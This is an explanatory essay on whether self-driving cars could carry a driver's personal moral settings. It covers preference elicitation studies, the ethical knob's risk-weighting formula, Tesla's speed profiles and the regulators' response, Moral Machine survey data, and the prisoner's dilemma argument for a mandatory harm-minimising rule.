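A driver's answers can look inconsistent because the model is wrong about how the driver decides. The father in the family car, for instance, changes his answer when his daughter is on board. If the questionnaire never mentions her, and he pictures her in some dilemmas but not others, the computer will treat the differences in his answers as noise, even though they come from a steady conviction.

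In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues studied this kind of error with simulated people. Active learning uses the answers so far to pick the next question, so that each question reveals as much as possible. This would appeal to a carmaker worried about annoying its customers with too many questions. Some methods pick the questions whose answers the model predicts with the least confidence. These tend to be close calls, where Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were least stable.

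Some of the simulated people changed their weights partway through. With five features, one of the two active learning methods that Keswani and colleagues tried recovered quickly. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither method did better than asking questions at random, and sometimes they did worse. Other simulated people decided by if-then rules while the software assumed they weighed features, or used information that the software lacked. The more the software's assumptions differed from how a person decided, the smaller the advantage of active learning over random questions. Active learning still worked well when the noise was small and the software had roughly the right kind of model. The simulations show how elicitation can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with drivers because no real people took part.

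In a later study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. They asked each person to choose between patients in three pairs and explain their thinking. Two of the pairs came from the kidney experiments, where people had often changed their answers about them.

Ten participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple sum of weights can't capture. One cared whether a patient had children but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others counted dependents only if the dependents, or the patient, were young. When the interviewers described several ways of deciding, many participants said adding up weights came closest to their own, but they could only rank the features, not give them precise weights. Software could still fit thresholds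 and combinations, though every extra rule would give it more to learn from the same number of answers.

Six of the 20 participants were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining it. One said that a patient's working hours shouldn't count, then noticed that they might indicate quality of life. Such changes are measurement errors if the machine has to match what people say. But if it has to match what they would endorse on reflection, the later answer is presumably better, and a questionnaire that doesn't collect reasons would have missed it. Keswani and colleagues mention in their earlier paper that people's values may be fairly stable even when they apply them inconsistently. If so, conversation would be a better way to find those values than having people judge another hundred pairs.

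### Choices that hide a wish for equality

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that the forced choices in the Moral Machine experiment can conceal a wish to treat people equally. If a survey offers only two outcomes, a person who thinks that age shouldn't matter still has to let either an old woman or a child die, and the answer then looks like a preference about age.

One reply is that enough forced choices can reveal that wish. If Anna ignores age, she should spare the old person about as often as the young one when everything else is balanced, and her weight for age should come out near zero. This works better for a large crowd than for one driver. With only a dozen answers, a few arbitrary picks can easily make it look as if Anna cares about age when she doesn't.

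Even a correct weight of zero for age is ambiguous. The driver may not care about age, may care but feel torn, or may think it wrong to consider age. The driver would object to the machine later using age to break a tie only in the last case. Interviews by Keswani and colleagues suggest that such convictions are common. Almost all participants volunteered that a patient's race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should be irrelevant. Some also worried that using other features would be unfair, and suggested giving these little weight or using them only to break ties.

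A questionnaire could fix part of the problem by offering "treat them the same" as an answer. Robohub's readers preferred to leave the choice to chance in the motorcyclist poll, so people seem to use such an option when they have it. But the car must still hit someone, so a driver who wants equal treatment needs a machine that can choose at random, and choosing at random would then reflect her values.

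### A car trained on two people's preferences

In August 2026, a team at Stony Brook University tried to train driving software directly on human moral judgments. *The Ethical Decision Head*, by Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), describes a component that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Two raters with no training in ethical theory compared pairs of possible responses and judged which was more ethically appropriate. A Bradley-Terry model turned their choices into a score, and the software learned to choose manoeuvres that scored well, in combination with some fixed safety rules.

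The researchers then compared the software's choices with a rule that minimises casualties among pedestrians. The choices matched the rule in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5 percent). When the researchers trained the software on a fixed reward instead of human feedback, agreement with the rule peaked at 90.3 percent. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters favoured self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the software learned this preference faithfully.

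The 42.5 percent measures agreement with a principle that the raters never claimed to hold, not whether the software reflected their values. If they preferred self-sacrifice, software that copied them perfectly would also score badly. To test accuracy in Riehle's sense, the researchers would have had to hold back some of each rater's choices and see whether the software predicted them. They also combined the two raters' choices into one model, so it doesn't represent either person.

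The details give some reason to doubt that the software copied anyone faithfully. Swerving left minimised casualties in half of the 200 scenarios, but the software trained on human feedback never did it. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why it would avoid one side of the road. Mbrice and colleagues deny in their discussion that the result is an artifact of model failure, but in one caption they attribute the gap to the scoring model fitting noise in the raters' preferences, which seems more plausible.

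Two raters are also too few to show what people in general prefer, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. Any pattern in their choices could be a quirk of one of them. For a personal machine, a sample of one would be enough if the software predicted that person well, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it would. The experiment does show that a developer who trains a car on people's case-by-case judgments shouldn't expect the car to follow a general principle, even one those people might accept if asked.

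### Language models in place of a questionnaire

A carmaker could describe a driver to a large language model, the kind of AI used in chatbots, and have it answer moral dilemmas for her without a new survey. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the 2018 model, tested something similar. They told three language models to answer as, for example, a man, a very religious person or someone with a PhD, and compared the answers with those of the matching groups in the human survey.

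Without a persona, GPT-4o came closest of the three models to human answers, but giving it a persona often didn't help. Its distance from the average of all respondents was 0.852 without a persona, where zero means identical preferences across nine factors. With a persona, its distance from the matching group of respondents exceeded 0.852 in 8 of 14 cases, and reached 1.160 for the progressive persona. Conservative and progressive respondents answered much alike, but GPT-4o's answers differed widely between the two personas. Its usual preference for people of higher social status even reversed when it answered as a progressive. All three models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may exaggerate differences between groups less.

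Such a persona would be a poor substitute for a driver even if it matched her group exactly. Two progressive women with PhDs can disagree about the child in the tunnel, and a machine that gave them the same answer because of those labels would stereotype at least one of them.

Larger models don't solve this either. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 language model versions with the survey's overall human average. Making a model ten times larger reduced its distance from the average by about 21 percent. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the average, especially among smaller models. But closeness to the average is the wrong target for a personal machine, because if Anna has unusual views, a model that moves towards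 the average may move away from hers.

Neither study gave a language model one person's answers and reasons and checked whether it could predict her other choices. That would be a fairer test of whether a model could stand in for a driver. A language model might also be a useful interviewer, asking Anna why she chose the wall and whether she would choose it again. This might help because the people in the kidney interviews revealed more about their values when they had to explain them.

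### How accurate is accurate enough

Defenders of a personal machine can point out that the errors aren't spread evenly. People were almost perfectly consistent about easy pairs of patients and wavered mostly when their own weights gave two patients similar scores. If Anna is torn between two outcomes, a machine that picks either one hardly misrepresents her. The machine would be most reliable where she has a firm view, which is where a mistake would wrong her most.

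This reply works well for the driver but less well for the people in front of the car. Boerstler and colleagues note that patients care which of them is chosen even when the person deciding is indifferent. They think single surveys may be adequate where 80 to 90 percent stability is enough, but that policies on grave matters shouldn't rest on studies that never check whether answers change over time.

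Their own remedy is to ask the same question again. Suppose Anna gives her usual answer to a hard question 86 percent of the time, and her answers on different days are independent. The majority of five answers would then match her usual one about 98 percent of the time. For someone who gives her usual answer only 60 percent of the time, the majority would match it about 68 percent of the time, and it is doubtful that she has a settled view. Repetition also tries people's patience. In the larger kidney study, only 29 of the 82 people who signed up answered all 600 questions. Carmakers who doubted that customers would answer such a question once are unlikely to want to ask it every day for two weeks.

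The machine could instead record that the driver is unsure. A hospital's software could abstain in a close case and pass it to a doctor, but a car with a sleeping driver has nobody to ask. It would need a fallback, such as a random choice or a rule set by the manufacturer or the state. Anna might accept that, and a coin toss may suit her if she really is indifferent. But in the cases she finds hardest, the decision would no longer come from her values, and Riehle wanted the driver to make those decisions.

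Coarse settings avoid most of the measurement problem. With the ethical knob, Anna can read three descriptions and pick one, so nobody needs to infer her weights from paired choices. Her choice may still depend on what she has in mind, as it did for many of Takaguchi and colleagues' respondents when they pictured a young relative in the car. But Anna can see that her setting has changed and say why, which she couldn't do with a long list of fitted weights. She does lose the fine detail of Riehle's proposal.

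## From encoded values to steering and braking

Suppose Anna's car has an accurate record of her values. It still has to turn them into steering or braking, and the outcome is usually uncertain. A swerve into a wall might kill her or only bruise her, and a pedestrian might jump clear. So her values must be in a form that the car can combine with probabilities.

### Weights and probabilities

Contissa and colleagues work out how a car could do this. The sliding version of their ethical knob sets a number x between 0 and 1, which is the weight of the passenger's life. The life of a third party, meaning someone outside the car who didn't choose its setting, then has the weight 1 − x. For each manoeuvre, the car calculates the expected disutility, which is the probability of a death multiplied by the weight of the life at risk:

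Swerving: x × P(passenger dies)

Staying on course: (1 − x) × P(third party dies)

The car takes whichever manoeuvre has the lower figure.

In the main example, x is 0.6, so the passenger's life has a weight of 0.6 and the pedestrian's 0.4. Swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and staying on course would kill the pedestrian with probability 0.9. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying, so the car swerves even though the setting favours its passenger. If the pedestrian's probability of dying is only 0.7, the weighted risk of staying falls to 0.28 and the car stays on course. An impartial car, with x at 0.5, would still swerve (0.25 against 0.35), so here the passenger's preference changes who is put in danger.

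The switching point is the weight at which the two manoeuvres come out equal:

x × P(passenger dies) = (1 − x) × P(third party dies)

x = P(third party dies) ÷ [P(passenger dies) + P(third party dies)]

The car swerves when the weight is below the switching point and stays on course when it is above. The switching point is 0.9/1.4, or 0.643, in the first case and 0.7/1.2, or 0.583, in the second. A weight of 0.6 lies between them, so the car swerves in the first case and stays on course in the second.

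A car set to 0.6 will swerve only if the pedestrian's danger is more than 1.5 times the passenger's. The ratio is 1.8 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the car swerves only in the first. A modest difference in values would seldom matter. Two drivers with settings of 0.5 and 0.6 would get the same manoeuvre unless the pedestrian's danger was between 1 and 1.5 times the passenger's.

### Small errors near the switching point

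Within that range, however, a small error is enough to reverse what the car does. Suppose Anna's true weight is 0.62, but the machine has inferred 0.66 from her answers. The car then stays on course when she would want it to swerve. An error of 0.04 wouldn't be surprising in a weight inferred from a few dozen answers.

Mistakes about the road have the same effect. With x at 0.6 and a 0.5 risk to the passenger, the car swerves when its estimate of the pedestrian's probability of dying reaches 0.75, so misjudging 0.76 as 0.74 would keep it on course. That estimate depends on the car's speed, the grip of the road, the pedestrian's age and what he does in the next half second. Probably no car could get it right to two decimal places.

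As with her close calls on the questionnaire, these errors matter less to Anna than to the pedestrian. In the first case, the two manoeuvres differ by only about 0.03 on her scale, but his chance of dying is 0.9 if the car stays and zero if it swerves.

### What an extreme setting does

When the dangers are very unequal, small errors don't matter and only an extreme setting can change the result. Contissa and colleagues imagine a car that will certainly kill a pedestrian if it stays on course and has a 10 percent chance of killing its passenger if it swerves. The car swerves unless x is above 0.909, so almost any driver's car would swerve. With x at 0.95, though, the weighted harm is 0.095 for swerving and 0.05 for staying on course, so the car stays on course and kills the pedestrian, even though swerving had a 90 percent chance of killing nobody.

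They also describe a passenger who values her own life 99 times as much as a stranger's. Her car would kill the stranger to spare her a 2 percent risk of dying.

| Passenger's weight (x) | Risk to passenger if car swerves | Risk to third party if car stays | Swerving | Staying | Switching point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.643 | Swerves |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.300 | 0.280 | 0.583 | Stays |
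| 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.909 | Stays |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.980 | Stays |

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept such behaviour. Few drivers would probably want it if they understood it. The egoistic mode of the simpler knob sounds reasonable when one of two people is certain to die. But when outcomes are uncertain, always preferring the passenger means setting x to 1, and the car would then kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger any risk, however tiny. A driver who chooses 0.95 because she wants the car to protect her may not know that she has agreed to the certain death of a pedestrian to avoid a 6 percent risk to herself. A carmaker could tell her so in those words before saving the setting, and some drivers would presumably turn the knob back.

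### What a single weight leaves out

The basic formula covers one passenger, one third party and one kind of harm. Multiplying each figure by the number of people at risk extends it to larger groups. Contissa and colleagues change their first example so that four passengers are in the car and two people are in front of it. The figure for swerving is now 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 and the figure for staying on course is 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, so the car stays on course.

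Injuries are harder to handle than deaths. If death is the only harm that counts, a car that must choose between a 5 percent risk of killing Anna and the certainty of paralysing a pedestrian will paralyse the pedestrian, even on the impartial setting. To avoid this, somebody has to decide how bad paralysis is compared with death. Contissa and colleagues use illustrative numbers for a case where the car can stay on course and make one pedestrian paraplegic, a harm of 0.6, or swerve and cost three passers-by a leg each, a harm of 0.3 per person. Staying on course causes less total harm, 0.6 compared with 0.9. Someone who thinks the worst-off person should have priority might prefer to swerve, so that nobody suffers more than 0.3.

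Nobody in the car is at risk in that example, so the knob does nothing and the car needs another rule. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed giving priority to the worst-off person, while Contissa and colleagues prefer to minimise expected deaths. They compare the two rules in a case where staying on course gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of dying, and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 chance. Under Leben's rule the car swerves, because the greatest risk anyone faces is then 0.6. Under theirs it stays on course, because 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than 1.8. They point out that a person who didn't know which of the four she would be should want the car to stay on course, because her chance of dying would be 0.225 rather than 0.45.

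That seems a good argument for their rule. But a driver might disagree, and Riehle's machine would have to use that driver's rule for combining harms as well as her weights.

Some drivers also care whether the car does the harm or lets it happen. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Geoff Keeling (2019) describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit the crowd and kill them. The car could instead accelerate into the motorcyclist, which would kill him but deflect the skid. A car that minimises deaths would accelerate, but Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, because requiring it to kill the motorcyclist is too demanding.

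Contissa and colleagues set aside the distinction between killing and letting die because the passenger chooses the setting before the accident. A human driver who freezes may only have let the harm happen, but a person who programs a car to stay on course has chosen that result deliberately. This doesn't quite follow. A surgeon can decide years in advance never to kill one patient for organs that would save five others, and if the five later die, she has still let them die rather than killed them. So Anna could decide in advance that her car must never run down a bystander to save a crowd.

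A better reason to ignore the distinction in Riehle's example is that Anna's car is itself the danger to the three children, the old lady and Anna, so it will kill somebody whichever way it goes. Keeling discusses a similar case by the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which a driver must steer a runaway trolley towards five workmen or towards one. On Foot's view, the driver chooses between killing five and killing one, and neither option is a case of letting people die. The distinction still matters when the danger comes from something else, such as the skidding motorcycle.

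Keeling mentions two other considerations that simple dilemmas leave out: who caused the collision, and special obligations, such as a manufacturer's possible duty to protect its passengers. Anna might give less weight to a man who ran across a motorway than to one on a crossing, and more to her own son than to either.

The car can still calculate what to do. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, as Keeling explains it, the car assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a value to each outcome. For each action, it multiplies the values by their probabilities and adds the results, then picks the action with the highest total. An outcome can include the fact that the car killed someone instead of letting him die, or that he was at fault. But with each added fact, the machine has more to learn about Anna and more to detect on the road before it can act.

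### Whether such dilemmas ever happen

All of these cases assume that a car will face a choice between victims and detect that it is facing one. The usual supporting example, which Keeling repeats, is a two-lane bridge where a bus swerves into the car's path. The car can brake and still hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose argument Keeling reports, doubts that a car could face an unavoidable collision and still have enough control to choose whom to hit. A slow car can probably avoid hitting anyone, and a car travelling too fast to avoid a collision probably can't steer precisely enough to select a victim.

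The car must also recognise the people involved. A self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the software apparently switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), summarising the official investigation, puts the first detection about six seconds before the impact. A car at city speed can stop in far less time than that, so software that recognised her would have faced no dilemma. If the software couldn't identify her as a person, it couldn't have applied a driver's views on the old and the young either. Cars have improved since 2018, but better recognition also lets a car brake earlier, so it may remove more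 dilemmas than it makes solvable.

Keeling argues that these dilemmas would matter even if they never happened. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law shows how pressure, volume and temperature affect one another in real gases. Similarly, an artificial case can show that something matters morally, such as the difference between killing and letting die, because it holds everything else fixed.

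Other critics say that real collisions involve uncertainty, which makes them a different kind of problem from choices with known outcomes. Keeling answers that uncertainty changes how a car should combine the values of possible outcomes, but someone still has to decide what those values are. Contissa and colleagues' model supports his point, since its probabilities are of no use until someone assigns weights to the lives involved.

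Keeling's replies are convincing, but they don't defend Riehle's machine. Keeling thinks philosophers can use trolley cases to work out what matters, and engineers can take the results into account when they design a car. But he accepts as decisive the objection that a car can't run an algorithm that takes in a dilemma and picks the victim. Such an algorithm would need data on who is in the collision and how likely each person is to survive. It would also have to follow explicit rules, while most driving software learns from examples. Riehle's example of a personal moral machine is an algorithm of this kind, with a different version for each driver.

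The concession may be slightly too generous. The knob needs only estimated probabilities, and the Stony Brook experiment showed that developers can train software on people's judgments without writing those judgments out as rules. But the rarity of crashes is again a problem when software learns from examples. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* points out that crashes are a small part of a car's data, so the software has little to learn from. Simulated crashes could fill some of the gap if they resemble real ones.

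### Values in ordinary driving

A stronger defence of the machine is that a driver's values affect other people long before any crash. A car approaching a crossing has to decide how hard to brake when a pedestrian might step out. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) gives the distance a car keeps from others as an example of deciding how to distribute risk fairly. Chen and colleagues credit Lin with the similar point that how a car brakes, follows other vehicles and passes cyclists are moral choices about risk. They consider these everyday choices more serious than the occasional dilemma.

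The formula for the knob works here too, with much smaller numbers. For example, when a car passes a cyclist on a narrow road, moving half a metre towards the oncoming lane might reduce the cyclist's chance of dying by three in ten million and increase the passenger's by two in ten million. The switching point is 3/5, or 0.6, so a car with a lower setting moves over and a car with a higher one doesn't. Nobody would notice the difference on one trip, but over ten million such passes, moving over would save about three cyclists and kill about two passengers.

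These invented figures show why the rarity of life-or-death dilemmas is no objection to this version of the machine. A car makes choices like this one all the time, and it doesn't need to know that anyone is about to die to make them. It also doesn't need to tell an old lady from a child, although it might leave more room for the child if it could tell them apart.

Speed doesn't fit the formula as neatly, because driving more slowly usually makes both the passenger and the pedestrian safer, but the passenger loses time. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car going 45 km/h has 2.25 times the braking distance of one going 30 km/h. To choose between those speeds on Anna's behalf, the machine would need a measure of how much extra danger to other people she would accept to save a minute, and x doesn't represent that.

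Ordinary driving also makes it harder to justify leaving the choice to the driver. Millar argued that drivers should choose because the child in the tunnel presents them with an end-of-life decision. A driver who wants to get home five minutes sooner isn't making that kind of decision, and other people bear most of the added risk. So the more a personal moral machine deals with ordinary driving, the more it would do, but the less Millar's argument supports it.

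### Tesla's Mad Max profile

Some cars on sale already let drivers adjust part of this. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. The Model S manual's chapter on the system, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five speed profiles. Sloth drives under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes with few lane changes, and Standard matches the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max drives faster still, with even more lane changes. The default is Sloth. If the driver picks another profile, the car saves that choice under her name for the next trip.

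Tesla explains in release notes reproduced by Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5* that more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed. The scroll wheel on the steering wheel now selects the profile, whereas it used to set exactly how far above the limit the car could go. So the driver chooses a manner of driving and leaves the precise speed to the software, which is a little closer to what Riehle had in mind. Tesla's 2021 profiles also changed how closely the car followed the one in front, as Not Tesla App's *Tesla introducing Autopilot driving styles with FSD profiles* reported at the time, but the current manual mentions only speed and lane changes.

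The next version gives the profiles more influence. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for this version, which reached its first customers in November. The car monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster profiles. It can also slow down for speed cameras, but the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. If she cancels it twice at the same camera, the car no longer slows down there, so in a very small way it learns how she wants to behave and does it for her.

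Tesla's profiles resemble the slider Martin Stein suggested to Riehle. Customers choose how fast they want to go and are never asked the question that carmakers thought would deter them.

### What regulators have done about it

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla about Mad Max soon after the mode appeared. *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025), a Reuters report, said some drivers had written on social media that cars in this mode could exceed posted speed limits. Tesla had reposted a description of the mode as ideal for anyone running late. NHTSA said it was gathering information and that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic laws.

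NHTSA had opened a larger investigation into FSD about two weeks earlier, on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and violations such as driving through red lights. Shepardson gives the initial count as 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December NHTSA knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla faces tough questions from US regulator as FSD probe widens*. These counts are for FSD as a whole, and the first 58 reports came in before NHTSA asked about Mad Max, so the counts are poor evidence of how much danger that profile adds.

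European regulators have limited the setting. Tesla drivers there could set the system to go up to 50 percent over the speed limit, which allowed 150 km/h on a road with a limit of 100. A November 2026 update reduced the margin to 10 percent, according to Vincent Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*. In a 30 km/h zone, the highest speed a driver can select fell from 45 km/h to 33, according to the Romanian article *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa. Ce restricții apar*. The margin also returns to zero at the start of each trip, so the car no longer saves the driver's choice from one trip to the next.

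The Dutch vehicle authority approved the change after Germany made the lower margin a condition of supporting EU-wide approval. Sweden wants no margin at all. Tests by a Belgian road-safety group had added to the pressure. The group found that FSD exceeded the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested and attempted to pass cyclists illegally, according to Michael Sinkewicz's *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (2026).

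### Why the profile is only a partial analogy

FSD is a level 2 system, so Anna couldn't sleep while using it. Tesla's manual requires her to be ready to take over at all times and adds, "You are driving Model S at all times." She can override the car whenever she likes. In July 2026, federal investigators confirmed that one driver had done so in a fatal crash (Ian Carlos Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). When NHTSA holds the human responsible, it does so because a human is driving, which doesn't settle whether Anna would be responsible for a setting that took effect while she slept.

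A profile also reveals very little about her values. She may choose Mad Max because she is late, enjoys speed or trusts the software, and none of these implies that she values her life above a cyclist's. She can't combine fast motorway driving with extra room around bicycles, because Tesla decides what each profile includes. If the car had to hit either the old lady or the children, nothing in the manual suggests that the profile would affect which it hit.

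Tesla's robotaxis are closer to the cars Riehle had in mind, since they have no driver to supervise them. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate about 1,000 Tesla vehicles for speeding in active school zones while driving themselves. NHTSA can't answer this petition by saying that a human driver is responsible. According to La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026), the petition describes four incidents, none involving a crash or injury, and NHTSA has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open an investigation.

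## What happens when drivers disagree

Tesla's speed profiles already put cars with different priorities on the same street. If every car had a personal moral machine, cars would also differ in whom they would hit. Riehle accepted this because he never wanted one universal answer. Whether this is a problem depends on how much drivers disagree and how one driver's choice affects everyone else.

### How much people disagree

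Most of the data comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which opened to the public in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Users judged dilemmas in sets of 13. In each dilemma, they chose which of two groups the car should kill, and each group had one to five characters. The software also varied which group was in the car, who was crossing legally, and whom the car would hit if it stayed on course.

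The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues measure each preference as the difference between the probabilities of sparing each group. For age the difference was 0.49, so users spared the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time and the older group about 25.5 percent. Some users who spared the older group may have been reacting to something else, such as young people crossing illegally. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was weak. In Riehle's case, most people would probably rather hit the old lady than the three children, but they would disagree more about whether the car should kill its own passenger instead.

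The answers also varied by country. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries with at least 100 users each and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with historical ties to France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where users also had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. In richer countries with a stronger rule of law, users were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally. Spain is in the Western cluster, so a family driving there from France would enter a country with different average preferences.

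A driver's background reveals little about her moral preferences. Awad and colleagues had data on the age, education, gender, income, politics and religion of 492,921 Moral Machine users. None of these six characteristics changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1, and none reversed a preference. A carmaker therefore couldn't guess a driver's values from these details and would have to ask about her values directly, as Riehle's machine would.

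Awad and colleagues warn that the site's users chose to visit it, so they may not represent their countries. Users also judged as onlookers, saying what the car should do without being asked to imagine that they or their relatives were inside.

### One car for other people, another for oneself

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of Americans in 2015. In the first, 76 percent of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 percent of respondents approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people saved.

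Respondents were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. In the third survey, 259 people rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to buy two kinds of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers, and 19 for a car that minimised casualties and would sacrifice both the respondent and a relative. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several programs. A program that would kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car the respondents would buy themselves.

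Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to benefit from other people's restraint without showing any. Governments often solve such problems with a law, but most respondents didn't want one here. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues add that public debate was only beginning and these answers may change.

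Later studies only partly confirm the earlier findings. Buyers in the UK and Japan also disliked mandates, but fewer than a quarter in either country wanted their own car to save its occupants. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) gave 1,807 people in Germany a less drastic choice. Each person saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and moved it sideways with a slider. Moving the car closer to a vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a crash.

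On average, people moved the self-driving car away from the vehicle with more people in it. They did this about as much when they imagined themselves inside the car as when it was empty. In a follow-up, 92 percent knew that the middle was the safest place for them, so most of them probably accepted the extra risk knowingly.

The passengers in Krügel and Uhl's study made only a small sacrifice, and it was hypothetical. With five people on one side and one on the other, the trend that Krügel and Uhl fitted to the passengers' answers puts the car only about eight steps off centre on a 99-step slider. They want someone to repeat the study with participants who lose money when "their" car crashes. Still, people who refuse to die for strangers may well accept slightly more danger for them, and ordinary driving mostly involves choices about such small changes in risk.

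### The liberal case for a personal setting

A personal ethics setting would treat disagreement about crashes the way a liberal state treats disagreement about religion, by letting people follow their own views rather than deciding who is right. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on a well-known reply to this idea, describes it as partitioning the moral decision space. Neither the government nor the carmaker has the moral authority to answer for everybody, so each person answers for her own car. A driver who would die for a child and a driver who wouldn't can both live by their convictions without having to agree.

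The comparison with religion is weak in one respect, because a driver's neighbours can ignore how she prays, but a car setting that protects her moves some of the danger to people outside the car. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whose reply Pan's slides present, think letting drivers choose would make everyone worse off, including those who wanted the choice.

### Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma

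In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but if everyone acts selfishly they all do worse than if they had cooperated. Gogoll and Müller argue that personal ethics settings would lead to one. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. With a personal ethics setting, each driver can have a car that protects its occupants or a car that minimises harm overall.
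2. Each person will sometimes be in the car that has to choose, and sometimes among the people it may hit.
3. If every car minimised harm, traffic would be as safe as possible for everyone.
4. Whatever other cars do, a driver is safer if her own car protects her.
5. So drivers will choose the protective setting, including those who wish that nobody would.
6. Everyone then faces a greater risk than if all cars minimised harm.
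7. No driver can solve this by changing her own setting, so a mandatory setting that minimises harm is in everyone's interest.

An invented case shows how the fourth and sixth steps can both be true. Each dilemma sets one occupant against three other people, and either the occupant or all three must die. Anna is equally likely to be any of the four. An impartial car sacrifices its occupant, and a selfish car kills the other three. This is Anna's risk of death in each dilemma:

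| | All other cars impartial | All other cars selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's car impartial | 0.25 | 1 |
| Anna's car selfish | 0 | 0.75 |

If all cars are impartial, she dies only when she is the occupant, which happens a quarter of the time. If only her car is selfish, she always survives, because it protects her when she is inside and other people's cars spare her when she is outside. If all cars are selfish, she dies unless she is the occupant. If only hers is impartial, she dies in all four positions.

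The selfish setting lowers her risk by 0.25 in both columns, so she doesn't need to know what other drivers have chosen. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, and it is dominant for every other driver too. If they all choose it, each faces a risk of 0.75 instead of the 0.25 they could have had, and each dilemma kills three people instead of one.

In Gogoll and Müller's example, as Pan presents it, three people are travelling in two cars. Selfish settings lead to 1.5 expected deaths, and a harm-minimising rule leads to one. Presumably one car carries two people and the other carries one, and either car's setting is equally likely to decide who dies. With selfish settings, two people die if the lone traveller's car decides and one dies if the other car decides, which averages 1.5. The harm-minimising rule always sacrifices the lone traveller. Since each of the three is equally likely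 to be that person, everyone's risk falls from a half to a third.

Nobody has to believe that minimising deaths is morally right to accept this argument. It is enough to want a lower risk of dying.

### Who gains from a common rule

The size of the loss depends on how many people are on each side. If each dilemma sets one occupant against n others, and Anna is equally likely to be any of them, her risk is

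1 ÷ (n + 1) if all cars are impartial

n ÷ (n + 1) if all cars are selfish

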